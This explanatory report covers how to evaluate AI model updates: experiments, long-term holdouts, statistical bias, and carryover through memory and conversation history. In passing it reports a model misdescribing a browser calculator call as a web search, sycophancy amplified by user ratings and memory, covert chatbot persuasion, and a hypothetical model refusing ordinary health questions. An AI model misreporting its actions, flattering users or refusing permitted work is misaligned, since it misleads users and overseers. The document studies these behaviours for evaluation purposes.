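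Teams still need the experiments even when they have offline tests. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests lead the company to ship a positive result. Teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to keep secondary metrics, such as crash rates or session length, from getting worse, and no offline test had flagged those problems. Spotify's changes mostly involve music and podcasts, so the percentages may be quite different for a chatbot. But AI models can also have unexpected side effects, and an experiment is a good way to find the common ones.

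For severe harms, developers have to rely much more on offline tests. A tester can write 1,000 requests for help with a weapon and send them all to a model in an afternoon, whereas an A/B test might run for weeks without including one. The offline result doesn't show how often users make such requests, but for a harm this serious, the developer mainly needs to know how the model responds to them.

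OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that falls between the two. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. It can then estimate how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use, without showing the new answers to anyone. OpenAI tried this before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, using people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking.

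Across several releases, the estimated rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were around tenfold. The method was better than OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common, at least for problems whose frequency changed a lot. It would also have revealed "calculator hacking", in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search.

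Replaying conversations makes large samples much easier to collect, but it can still miss rare harms. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that those cases still need adversarial testing. The company replaces only one answer per conversation, so it can't observe how a person would have reacted to the new model over several weeks. At the time of that report, OpenAI was still using its difficult-prompt tests for launch decisions.

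Outside researchers can also use a version of this method, without access to private conversations. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. That is too imprecise to detect a small decline, but it could reveal a large one.

Spotify also recommends running its AI judges on data from A/B tests to check whether the versions they rate higher do better with users. If not, the company adjusts the judges. This could make a safety judge worse. HH did better with users by the measures OpenAI was tracking, so a judge that correctly marked it down for flattery would have looked wrong, and adjusting the judge to match the experiment would have made it reward flattery. A developer could instead check its safety judges against conversations that experts have graded, or against how users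 are doing months later.

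## Long-term holdouts

Web companies use long-term holdouts to measure effects that a two-week A/B test misses. A holdout keeps a random group of users on an old version. Running one for an AI model would be harder, because some updates are safety fixes and developers retire old models quickly.

### Setting one up

Datadog, which sells software for running experiments, describes a design with three groups:

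1. Before the first change, the company assigns every user at random to one of the groups.
2. The *holdout* keeps the product as it was on that date.
3. The *winners-only* group gets every change that the company decides to ship, but takes part in no experiments.
4. Everyone else takes part in the ordinary A/B tests that decide what ships.
5. After some months, the company compares the holdout with the winners-only group.

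For a metric *X*,

joint effect = (mean of *X* in the winners-only group) − (mean of *X* in the holdout)

Most users have to be in the ordinary A/B tests for those tests to have enough power. Datadog puts their share at 90% to 98% of traffic. These users would make a poor comparison group for the holdout, because at any time some of them are receiving changes the company will later reject.

A long-term holdout measures the joint effect of everything the company shipped, including side effects too small for any single test to detect. It doesn't show which change caused them. The company also has to set aside the holdout group in advance, because once everyone has had an update there is no untouched group left.

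### Why the separate results don't add up

If a company has no holdout and instead adds up the gains from its A/B tests, the total is usually too high, mainly because of luck. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024) explains that a company is more likely to launch a change when the test has overestimated its effect.

Suppose a change does nothing, and the company ships it only if it passes a one-sided 5% test. The measured gain then has to exceed 1.645 standard errors. If Z is the measured gain in standard errors, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve, the average gain among useless changes that pass is

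E(Z | Z > 1.645) = φ(1.645) / 0.05 ≈ 0.103 / 0.05 ≈ 2.06

Out of 200 such changes, about ten would pass. With a standard error of 0.5%, each would appear to add about 1%, so together they would appear to improve the product by about 10%. A holdout would show no improvement beyond its own sampling error.

The exaggeration shrinks as the true effect grows:

| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of shipping | Average measured effect if shipped |
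|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.06 |
| 1 | 26% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.59 |
| 3 | 91% | 3.17 |

The same bias can make a company overrate its rule for choosing what to ship. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) warns that a rule can look good on past experiments because it exploited chance patterns in them, and then do badly on future ones.

Statistical corrections for luck are cheaper than a holdout. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe one for use at Meta. In its simplest form, the company multiplies each measured effect by

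v / (v + SE²)

where v is the variance of the true effects, which the company estimates from past experiments. If true effects vary about as much as the measurement error does, this halves every estimate. Mudd and colleagues' own version shrinks unusually large effects less. They tried it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, and its average error in predicting the second result was 21% smaller than that of the raw estimates.

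But Mudd and colleagues still add the corrected effects together, which ignores *interactions* (two changes may have a larger or smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects). Eppo, another company that sells experiment software, calls unexpected interactions rare and tiny, and doubts that they explain many large gaps between the summed effects and the effect measured with the holdout. Interactions may be more common or larger in AI models, because retraining a model can affect every answer, while a change to a website often affects one page. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined changes that had each looked beneficial, but together they made the model sycophantic.

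Effects also change over time. Eppo gives the example of a feature that people use because it is new and then lose interest in. If ten changes each add 2% in their two-week tests but only 0.5% after six months, the test results add up to 20% while the holdout shows about 5%. Short tests can also underestimate an effect. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, which found listeners to be three times as sensitive to the number of adverts as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

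### Facebook's nine-year holdout

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study used a group of Facebook users who had seen almost no advertising since joining. Facebook has maintained the group since 2013 by randomly assigning people to it when they open an account, without telling them. At the time of the study, it contained 0.5% of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, about 14.5 million people. Leathern's *OpenAI and the (Ads) Lessons of Social Media* quotes a former Meta employee who called it one of Facebook's most expensive holdouts.

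In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, of whom 13,449 were in the holdout. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a sum chosen at random from nine amounts between $5 and $100. A small share of the offers were real, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

The researchers then estimated the payment that half of users would accept. It was $31.95 for people without adverts and $31.04 for people with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25. Adverts may have made Facebook slightly less valuable to its users, but they probably didn't lower the median value by more than a tenth.

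The result depended a lot on the metric. People who saw adverts spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so a company that measured welfare by time spent would have concluded that adverts clearly harmed users.

Five of the seven authors worked at Meta during the research. The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it would have missed anyone the adverts had driven away. Facebook withheld only adverts from the holdout group, which still received its other updates. Withholding adverts from a random group for nine years is evidently possible, but keeping a whole product unchanged for that long would be much harder.

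### Pitfalls of long experiments

Missing users are a general problem in experiments that last for months. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that unstable cookies, survivorship bias, selection bias and perceived trends can affect the results more than the true difference between the groups does.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise a returning visitor. Someone who deletes it looks like a new user, so the company assigns them to a group again. If the holdout is 1% of users, almost everyone reassigned to it has already used the newer version. If these people make up 30% of the holdout and the newer version has had a lasting effect on them, a true difference of ten points would look like seven. Chatbots that require an account mostly avoid this problem, although people can open several accounts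 or share one.

Survivorship bias arises when users leave because of the change. Analytics Toolkit's *What does "Cookie Churn" mean?* explains that people who dislike a change visit less often or stop coming, which improves the average among those who remain. Suppose each group has 1,000 chatbot users. On the old version, 900 users rate their wellbeing 8 out of 10 and 100 vulnerable users rate theirs 4, for an average of 7.6. The new version lowers the vulnerable users' rating to 2, and half of them leave. The remaining 950 users average 7.7, so the new version looks slightly better even though it improved nobody's wellbeing.

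Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, simulated a streaming service that adds adverts between streams. Clicks on adverts rose in the first week, and the long-term effect among users who stayed was close to zero, but so many users left that total future clicks fell. Simionato and colleagues therefore multiply each period's average by the share of users still active before adding the periods up. This would not be enough for a safety question, because it would count a user who left in distress as zero harm. The company would have to follow up the users who left.

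Selection bias can arise if the company analyses only the people it managed to follow throughout. A study of six-month users would exclude someone who relies heavily on a chatbot during a two-week crisis and then deletes the account, although such users may be the most important to include.

A running average can also show a trend when the true effect is constant. Suppose an update has no effect, but its first week shows a 2% gain by chance. If each later week shows no gain, the running average falls to 1% after two weeks and 0.5% after four. On a graph, this looks like a novelty effect wearing off. Plotting each week separately, with its confidence interval, makes this mistake easier to avoid.

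### Two designs for AI models

A developer could keep some users on an old version of an AI model, or keep the old version only for testing. The first design is a holdout in the usual sense. It can show whether months of updates have left people lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot or more likely to stop using it than people who never got the updates. In the second design, the developer gives the frozen old version and the new model the same current prompts. This measures only the model's behaviour, much like the fixed baselines in offline tests.

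A user holdout and a frozen reference can give different results. Suppose the old and new versions flatter people equally when given the same prompts, but six months of using the new one has led people to ask for reassurance more often. A user holdout could detect this change, but the frozen reference would not show it.

A user holdout can be a small share of traffic if the service is big enough. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania implies about 800 million users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in that rate, the company would need about 1.1 million people in the holdout, which is only 0.14% of its users but more than a small company could hold out. Each group in an evenly split A/B test would need about twice as many people, because the holdout is compared with everyone else, a group so large that it adds almost no noise.

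The computing cost comes mostly from keeping a second system running, since the people in the holdout would be asking questions anyway. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. If a developer released an update every six weeks and started a new six-month holdout each time, it would have four or five old versions running at once. It would also have to preserve each version's system prompt, filters, routing and tools, or the people in the holdout would no longer be using the old version.

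A frozen reference is much cheaper. If it were given 100,000 prompts after each update, and updates came every six weeks, it would generate fewer than 900,000 answers a year. The developer could load the old model for each test and then shut it down, but would have to keep the weights for as long as it wanted to make comparisons.

The prompts should be recent, and both models should answer the same ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the full paper on OpenAI's replay method, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than it changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation came from changes to system prompts, and some may have come from changes in what people asked. An evaluator who compared one model's rate in January with another's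 in June could easily mistake those changes for an effect of the new model.

Replaying prompts also introduces errors. In a kind of A/A test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again and compared the results with what it had done in real use. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the live system. For calculator hacking, the method had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. Some of this error would probably cancel when comparing old and new models in the same artificial setting, unless the setting affected one more than the other.

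Long conversations are also difficult because they contain the current model's earlier replies. A frozen reference model that takes over partway through might imitate those replies and seem more like the current model than it is.

### What developers have tried

No AI developer appears to have publicly described a long-term user holdout for its models. OpenAI has the means to run one because it bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). Convert's *Statsig moves to Amplitude* gives the deal's value as $1.1 billion.

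Some people stay on old versions by choice rather than by random assignment. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. People who seek out a model from 2024 are surely different from people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be a poor way to measure the effects of later updates. Anthropic has made no similar promise for its other models.

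OpenAI has come closer to using frozen references. It replayed the same WildChat conversations with five of its models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had one AI judge grade all the answers for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI wanted to test the replay method, but the same procedure could track changes across updates. That would also require newer prompts, because the WildChat ones were at least two years old. Outsiders could use the same procedure as long as the old models were still available.

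### How long old models stay available

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. At OpenAI, the usual six months' notice falls to three for specialised models such as chat variants, and can be as short as two weeks for previews. These are the final dates for some snapshots on the developers' own APIs:

| Snapshot | Last day | Months since the date in its name |
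|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 22 January 2027 | 15 |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |

A company that builds a product on one of these APIs therefore has time for a six-month holdout if it starts early, but not for a nine-year holdout like Facebook's. It could keep 1% of its customers on an old snapshot while the others move to newer ones.

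Other services can drop a model much sooner. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-5.1's removal from ChatGPT to 11 March 2026, more than a year before its last day on the API. GitHub (2026) planned to remove Claude Opus 4.5 from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September 2026, nearly five months before Anthropic's date.

It may be impossible to test two models in the same way even while both are available. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject requests that change the temperature from its default. A tester who ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero can't repeat that test on these models. To compare them, the tester would have to rerun Opus 4.5 at the default temperature before it becomes unavailable in January.

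Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of them for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again at some point. Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this a step beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. For now, Anthropic could run a frozen reference model years later, but outsiders could not. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which might help an auditor with a large budget.

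*On model weight preservation* argues that keeping a model's weights might be reckless if, for example, the model could help build biological weapons, because somebody could steal the weights or the AI could copy itself elsewhere. The developer could instead delete the weights and keep the model's recorded answers as a behavioural baseline. The answers would still be useful for comparisons on old prompts, but nobody could find out how the model would have answered new ones.

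### Leaving some users without a safety fix

If an update makes a chatbot better at responding to people in crisis, everyone in a user holdout keeps getting the worse answers. Facebook's holdout was less harmful because it only withheld adverts, which few people would consider a loss.

One argument for keeping a holdout group on an older version is that nobody knows in advance whether a new version is safer. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor, so on that measure a holdout would have protected its members. The argument gets weaker as evidence builds up that a fix works, and it doesn't apply to a fault that the developer already knows is serious.

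The developer can also put fewer people at risk by using a smaller holdout. A 1% holdout of ChatGPT would contain about 8 million people. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and a fix would halve that number, about 2,800 people would miss the benefit. A holdout of 45,000 people would still have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and only about 16 people would miss out. The developer could reduce the harm further by ending the holdout as soon as the evidence is clear, provided it used a sequential test that allows for repeated looks at the data.

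Urgent fixes could go to everyone, including the holdout. This is fairly easy if the fix is a filter or a line in the system prompt. If it is in the new model's weights, the developer would have to retrain the old model separately, which would change the version it was trying to preserve. Either way, the developer could no longer use the holdout to measure the fix's effect. That seems acceptable when the fault is serious.

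Facebook didn't tell people that they were in its holdout. An AI developer could ask for volunteers, explain that they might stay on an older version for some months, and then randomly assign half of them to that version. The comparison would be fair for the volunteers, but they might differ from other users. People in distress may also struggle to give meaningful consent, and if the developer excluded them, the holdout couldn't show how the updates affected them.

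Replaying conversations avoids exposing anyone to the old model, but it still uses people's private messages. Williams and colleagues removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so their results may not hold for those uses. Replay is a good substitute for a user holdout only when the evaluation measures the model's answers rather than its effects on people.

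## Carryover from one version to the next

When a developer replaces a model, people keep the habits they formed with the old version, and the new version often receives their saved memories and unfinished conversations. A *carryover effect* is any effect of an earlier version that persists after the version has changed. Carryover makes versions harder to compare because a test of the new one may partly measure effects of the old one. Web companies have long studied carryover in their users. In AI systems, carryover can also persist in stored text and training data, where the web companies' methods help less.

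### Novelty, primacy and carryover

*Novelty* is people's initial interest in a change, which fades as they get used to it. With *primacy*, the benefit of a new version grows over time because people are slow to change old habits. Both alter the measured effect of a version while people are using it, whereas carryover remains after they stop. Primacy and carryover overlap, because the habits that slow people down come from the old version.

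*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank quickly each day. People had probably clicked because the button no longer did what they expected. Clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%, perhaps because people were checking whether it still worked. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying people.

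To estimate how much users' behaviour changes during an experiment, Sadeghi and colleagues compare the trends in the two groups:

learning = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

The estimate is the change in the treatment group's average from an earlier period to a later one, minus the change in the control group's average over the same time. If clicks per user fall from 12 to 9 in the treatment group and from 10 to 9.5 in the control group, the estimate is −3 − (−0.5) = −2.5. Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect of things like holidays, as long as they affect both groups equally.

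According to Kohavi and colleagues, most apparent trends are early chance results drifting back towards zero. If a change has no effect, the result after one day has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would contain 95% of results after three weeks. They also found no experiment in which novelty or primacy turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. A developer who expects people to come to like an unpopular update is therefore probably wrong.

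### Effects that outlasted experiments at Bing

In some Bing experiments, metrics unrelated to the change moved significantly. Many of these effects disappeared when the team reran the experiments with more users. The effects arose because Bing reused the same groups of users from one experiment to the next. If an experiment changed how one group behaved, the next experiment started with unequal groups.

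In one experiment, Bing gave two groups of users the same version for 7 days, then different versions for 47 days, and continued to monitor them after the experiment ended. The difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and its members had still not fully recovered after three months.

Kohavi and colleagues recommend assigning users to new groups for each experiment, which spreads the people affected by earlier experiments evenly between the groups. The team can also check the new groups on data from before the experiment. This check works as an A/A test and takes no extra time. If the groups already differ on an important metric, with a p-value below 0.2, the team draws new groups and checks again. One drawback is that experiments can no longer share a control group.

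Fresh assignment makes the comparison fair, but carryover remains in both groups. In an A/B test of a new chatbot, most people in either group may have spent months with the old one, so the result shows how well the new version suits people used to the old one. Kohavi and colleagues suggest looking separately at new users, who have no old habits. But new users may differ from existing ones in other ways, so their results are useful as a check on the main comparison, not as a replacement for it.

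### How Google measured what users learn

Google used carryover as a way to study its users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know whether showing people more or worse adverts teaches them to ignore adverts. Their method has three stages:

1. Both groups get the same version, to check that they behave alike.
2. The treatment group gets a changed version, usually for about three months.
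3. Both groups get the same version again, and Google compares them.

In the last stage,

learning = (mean of *X* in the former treatment group) − (mean of *X* in the former control group)

The groups are now seeing the same thing, so any difference beyond chance must come from what they saw before. Comparing them during the second stage would be much less reliable. The direct effect of different adverts is often far larger than the effect of learning, and it shifts with the season and other changes to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for those shifts with a statistical model.

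This design produces no results until the treatment ends, so the experiment also included another group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally had the control version. On any given day, this group and the long-term treatment group saw the same changed version, but only the long-term group was used to it. The results showed that people's willingness to click on adverts moved gradually towards a new stable level.

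*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on determined whether they learned to ignore adverts. Google cut the number of adverts in mobile search by about half over two years, and according to the paper this was good for both users and the business. A short A/B test might have favoured more adverts, because it would have counted the extra revenue before people learned to ignore them.

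An AI developer could use this method to find out whether a chatbot makes people less careful. Suppose one group uses a more confident-sounding version for three months while a second group uses a less confident one, and then both groups get the same version. If the first group now checks 20% of important answers against another source and the second checks 30%, the confident version has had a lasting effect that comparing the two versions' answers would not reveal.

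### Habits, trust and attachment

An update can make an AI more accurate and still make the people who use it perform worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective after an AI recommended an answer. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they worked out the right answer themselves. To do well, they had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

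Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it introduced new kinds of error, they did worse than they would have with the old AI until the players relearned when to trust the updated one.

The payments show how large the temporary loss can be. A player who knows exactly where the old AI fails earns an average of 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. In an extreme case, the new AI is right about all the objects the old one got wrong, but fails on a different 15%. A player with the old habits accepts 65% correct recommendations and 15% wrong ones, and earns

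0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents

After relearning, the same player earns 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents. A test just after the update would show a severe drop in earnings, and a later test would show a small improvement. Both results matter for a safety decision. If the AI were advising doctors, the errors made during relearning would harm patients.

Users may also relearn more slowly outside a game that shows them the result of every decision. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. It also cites evidence that simply telling people about an update can help repair their trust after a failure.

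People may also grow attached to a chatbot as they keep using it, and evaluators can easily mistake this for an effect of an update. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept summaries of earlier sessions, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no personal information. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their views of its competence and usefulness, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. If every participant had used the version with memory, the researchers could easily have attributed to memory changes that also happened without it.

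The most direct evidence of carryover from a chatbot comes from a side experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.101, about 60% of the original effect. If a developer fixed a bias like this overnight, some of its influence would probably remain weeks later.

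### Memories and past conversations

Many chatbots save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If the notes survive an update, the new version reads text that the old version helped to produce. Most safety tests start each conversation with an empty history, so they can't detect how the notes affect the new version's answers.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations between 38 students and GPT-4.1 Mini. They then gave five models these conversations, either in full or as short memory profiles, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it neither said nor implied that the person was in the wrong.

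| Model | Sycophantic answers, no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Without a history, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked the least sycophantic of the five models. With a memory profile, its sycophancy rate would be roughly 75%, well above GPT-5.1's. A developer that compared the two only without a history would have picked the more sycophantic one for users with memory switched on. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused part of the increase. The study is also small, and its AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters 81.5% of the time. But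 the differences between models are large enough that the effect of memory needs to be tested separately for each version.

OpenAI was more cautious about memory in its account of the flattering GPT-4o update, saying it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. This fits the results of Jain and colleagues, who found no significant effect of memory in two of their five models. Other researchers have built tests for the problem. *PersistBench* (2026) gives models memories containing false or extreme beliefs, asks open-ended questions, and checks whether the answers repeat those beliefs. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and concludes that they may increase sycophancy.

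An update can also arrive in the middle of a conversation. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write the early replies and another write the last one. For an old model A and a new model B, they measured

switch effect = (B's score after A's replies) − (B's score after its own replies)

On a test of following instructions that build up over a conversation, switching models partway through changed scores by about −8 to +13 points across nine models. Switching between GPT-5 models made almost no difference on a reading test, but on the instruction test GPT-5-nano scored about 11 points higher after replies from GPT-5.2 than after its own. A switch can therefore affect performance even when both models come from the same developer, and a new model's score in a fresh conversation may not apply to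 a conversation already under way.

*Agents*, which carry out tasks over many steps, can pick up habits from a longer record. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models between sessions of connected tasks such as shopping within a budget. They measured how far the new model moved towards the old one's behaviour:

shift = (new model with old history − new model with own history) / (old model − new model), where both models in the denominator have their own histories

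Suppose the old model checks the budget in 20% of sessions. The new model checks it in 80% without the old model's history, but in only 35% when it inherits that history. The shift is (35 − 80) / (20 − 80) = 0.75, so the new model has moved three-quarters of the way towards the old model's rate. In the real shopping task, a large Qwen model that inherited a smaller one's history mentioned budgets and verification almost as rarely as the smaller model did.

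Replacing the old history with a summary weakened these habits but did not always improve performance on the task. When the large model took over from the small one, summaries raised its average score from 23.7 to 29.9. When the small model took over from the large one, summaries lowered its score from 28.6 to 14.7, because the small model lost useful information, good examples to follow, or both. The safety concern is that an agent could pass every test in a fresh session and then repeat its predecessor's careless habits in ongoing work.

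Saved prompts could cause similar problems. A company might have told an old model to warn users repeatedly about medical risks because the model tended to forget. A more cautious new model might follow the same instruction by refusing ordinary health questions. The fault would come from combining the old prompt with the new model, so tests of the new model alone would miss it.

### Training data from earlier use

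The old version can also influence the new one through training. OpenAI added user ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025. It wrote that these ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the model's shift towards sycophancy, though its account doesn't show how much they contributed.

A simplified example shows how the effect could build up. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are flattering, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of flattering answers but only 50% of frank ones. If the next version copies the mix of styles among the answers that users liked, the odds of a flattering answer are multiplied by 60/50 with each update:

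new odds = old odds × 1.2

The share of flattering answers rises from 30% to 34% after one update and to about 52% after five, though each increase is small. Real training combines many signals, some of which reduce flattery, so these figures illustrate how flattery can build up across updates but don't estimate how quickly it is likely to do so.

Random assignment doesn't help here, because everyone who gets the new version gets the same trained weights. Even a version the company rejects could affect later ones if ratings from its A/B test go into their training data. To measure the effect, a developer could train two copies of the new version, one with data from the old version's conversations and one without. That may be affordable for fine-tuning, but probably not for a whole training run. Recording which snapshot produced each training example would be much cheaper, and would at least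 let staff investigate when an old fault reappears.

### Waiting periods and alternating versions

The simplest way to reduce carryover in people is to wait for it to fade before measuring anything. The persuasion results give a very rough idea of how long this could take. If the effect kept shrinking by the same proportion, the share left after t weeks would be

0.6^(t/3)

About 36% would remain after six weeks, and 10% after 13 to 14 weeks. Two measurements can't show whether attitudes fade along this curve, but if they do, a model that gets a new snapshot every six weeks would change again long before the wait was over. People also keep using chatbots while they wait, so the developer would have to give both groups the same version, as Google did.

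Another design has people alternate between versions. Half of them use version A for a period and then version B, while the others use B first. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which removes a lot of noise. The weakness is carryover. If B has a true effect of τ compared with A, and an amount c of that effect persists when people go back to A, the average difference between versions is

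measured effect = τ − c/2

If B lowers the share of answers people check by 10 points, and 6 points of that drop persist after they return to A, the experiment will show a drop of only 7 points. Using only the first period would give the correct figure, but the experiment would then lose the advantage of comparing each person with themselves. The developer could also discard the data from the first part of each period, if the effect fades quickly enough.

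Alternating versions therefore works much better for short-lived outcomes, such as whether an answer was useful, than for trust or dependence. Each version would also need its own memory. Otherwise, notes saved during a week with B would affect A's answers the week after.

### Tests with realistic histories

A developer can check for carryover in stored context by running the same safety prompts with different histories. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a new model before an upgrade. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which the user's messages stay the same and the new model takes over with the full history but without being told of the change.

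A reasonable set of tests would include:

- both versions with no history, to compare them with older results
- both versions with histories from the old one, to estimate what users will get on the day of the update
- the new version with histories of its own, to estimate what they will get some months later.

Before release, the new version has few real conversations, so the developer would have to simulate users. Both versions should have the same conversation history when the aim is to detect a change in the model itself. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared each model's answers from long conversations with its answers from fresh ones, and for all nine models tested, a standard statistical test wrongly reported that the answers came from different models.

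Long histories take a lot of compute to process. The average student in the study by Jain and colleagues produced about 34,000 tokens of conversation, so running 1,000 safety prompts with histories of that length would mean processing 34 million tokens. Memory profiles are much shorter and had a larger effect than full conversations on three of the five models, so they are probably the best place to start. Some models would still need to be tested with full conversations, since Llama 4 Scout was affected by them but not by the profiles.

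### An eight-week trial

Prompts can't show how a person changes after weeks of use. The main experiment by Velez and colleagues, which ran from June to October 2026, is a good model for testing this. They built their own chatbot service and ran the trial in stages:

1. People who already used AI brought a document in which their usual assistant described their preferences, so the new chatbot didn't start from nothing.
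2. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot for four weeks, and their trust in it rose slightly.
3. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others kept the ordinary chatbot.
4. A short survey measured everyone's views each week, and a longer one followed at the end.
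5. In the final survey, some people from the ordinary groups had one openly persuasive conversation, to compare a short test with prolonged use.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. A developer that ran only the short test and assumed eight weeks would do more would have been badly wrong. The subject seldom came up, and even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it, 40% of the treatment group never saw the argument. The estimated effect on those who did see it was 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument saw it more than twice as often as those with few openings, but they were no more persuaded.

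Random assignment is especially useful in a long trial, where the service may change partway through. Here, the service added news stories and suggested topics in September, but the comparison remained fair because every group got the same changes. With 2,566 people completing the final survey, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations.

To test an update, a developer could replace the persuasive chatbot with the new version and keep the control group on the old snapshot. The developer could use the weekly survey to measure loneliness, reliance on the chatbot or how often people check its answers. If everyone then used the same version for a few more weeks, the developer could see which differences lasted. Such a trial needs far fewer people than a holdout designed to detect rare crises, but with so few people the developer would learn little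 about those crises.

The participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and they knew they were in a study. People who use a chatbot for hours every night may react differently. A developer could recruit heavy users separately, with closer supervision and a rule for stopping early, since averaging their results with everyone else's could hide the effects on the people most at risk.

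## Which updates call for a new evaluation

A developer that doesn't repeat every safety test after each update needs a *re-evaluation trigger*, a rule for when new testing is required. Lawmakers and AI companies have written several such rules, based on the size of an update, its effect on behaviour, the part of the system it alters or the time since the last evaluation.

### Four kinds of trigger

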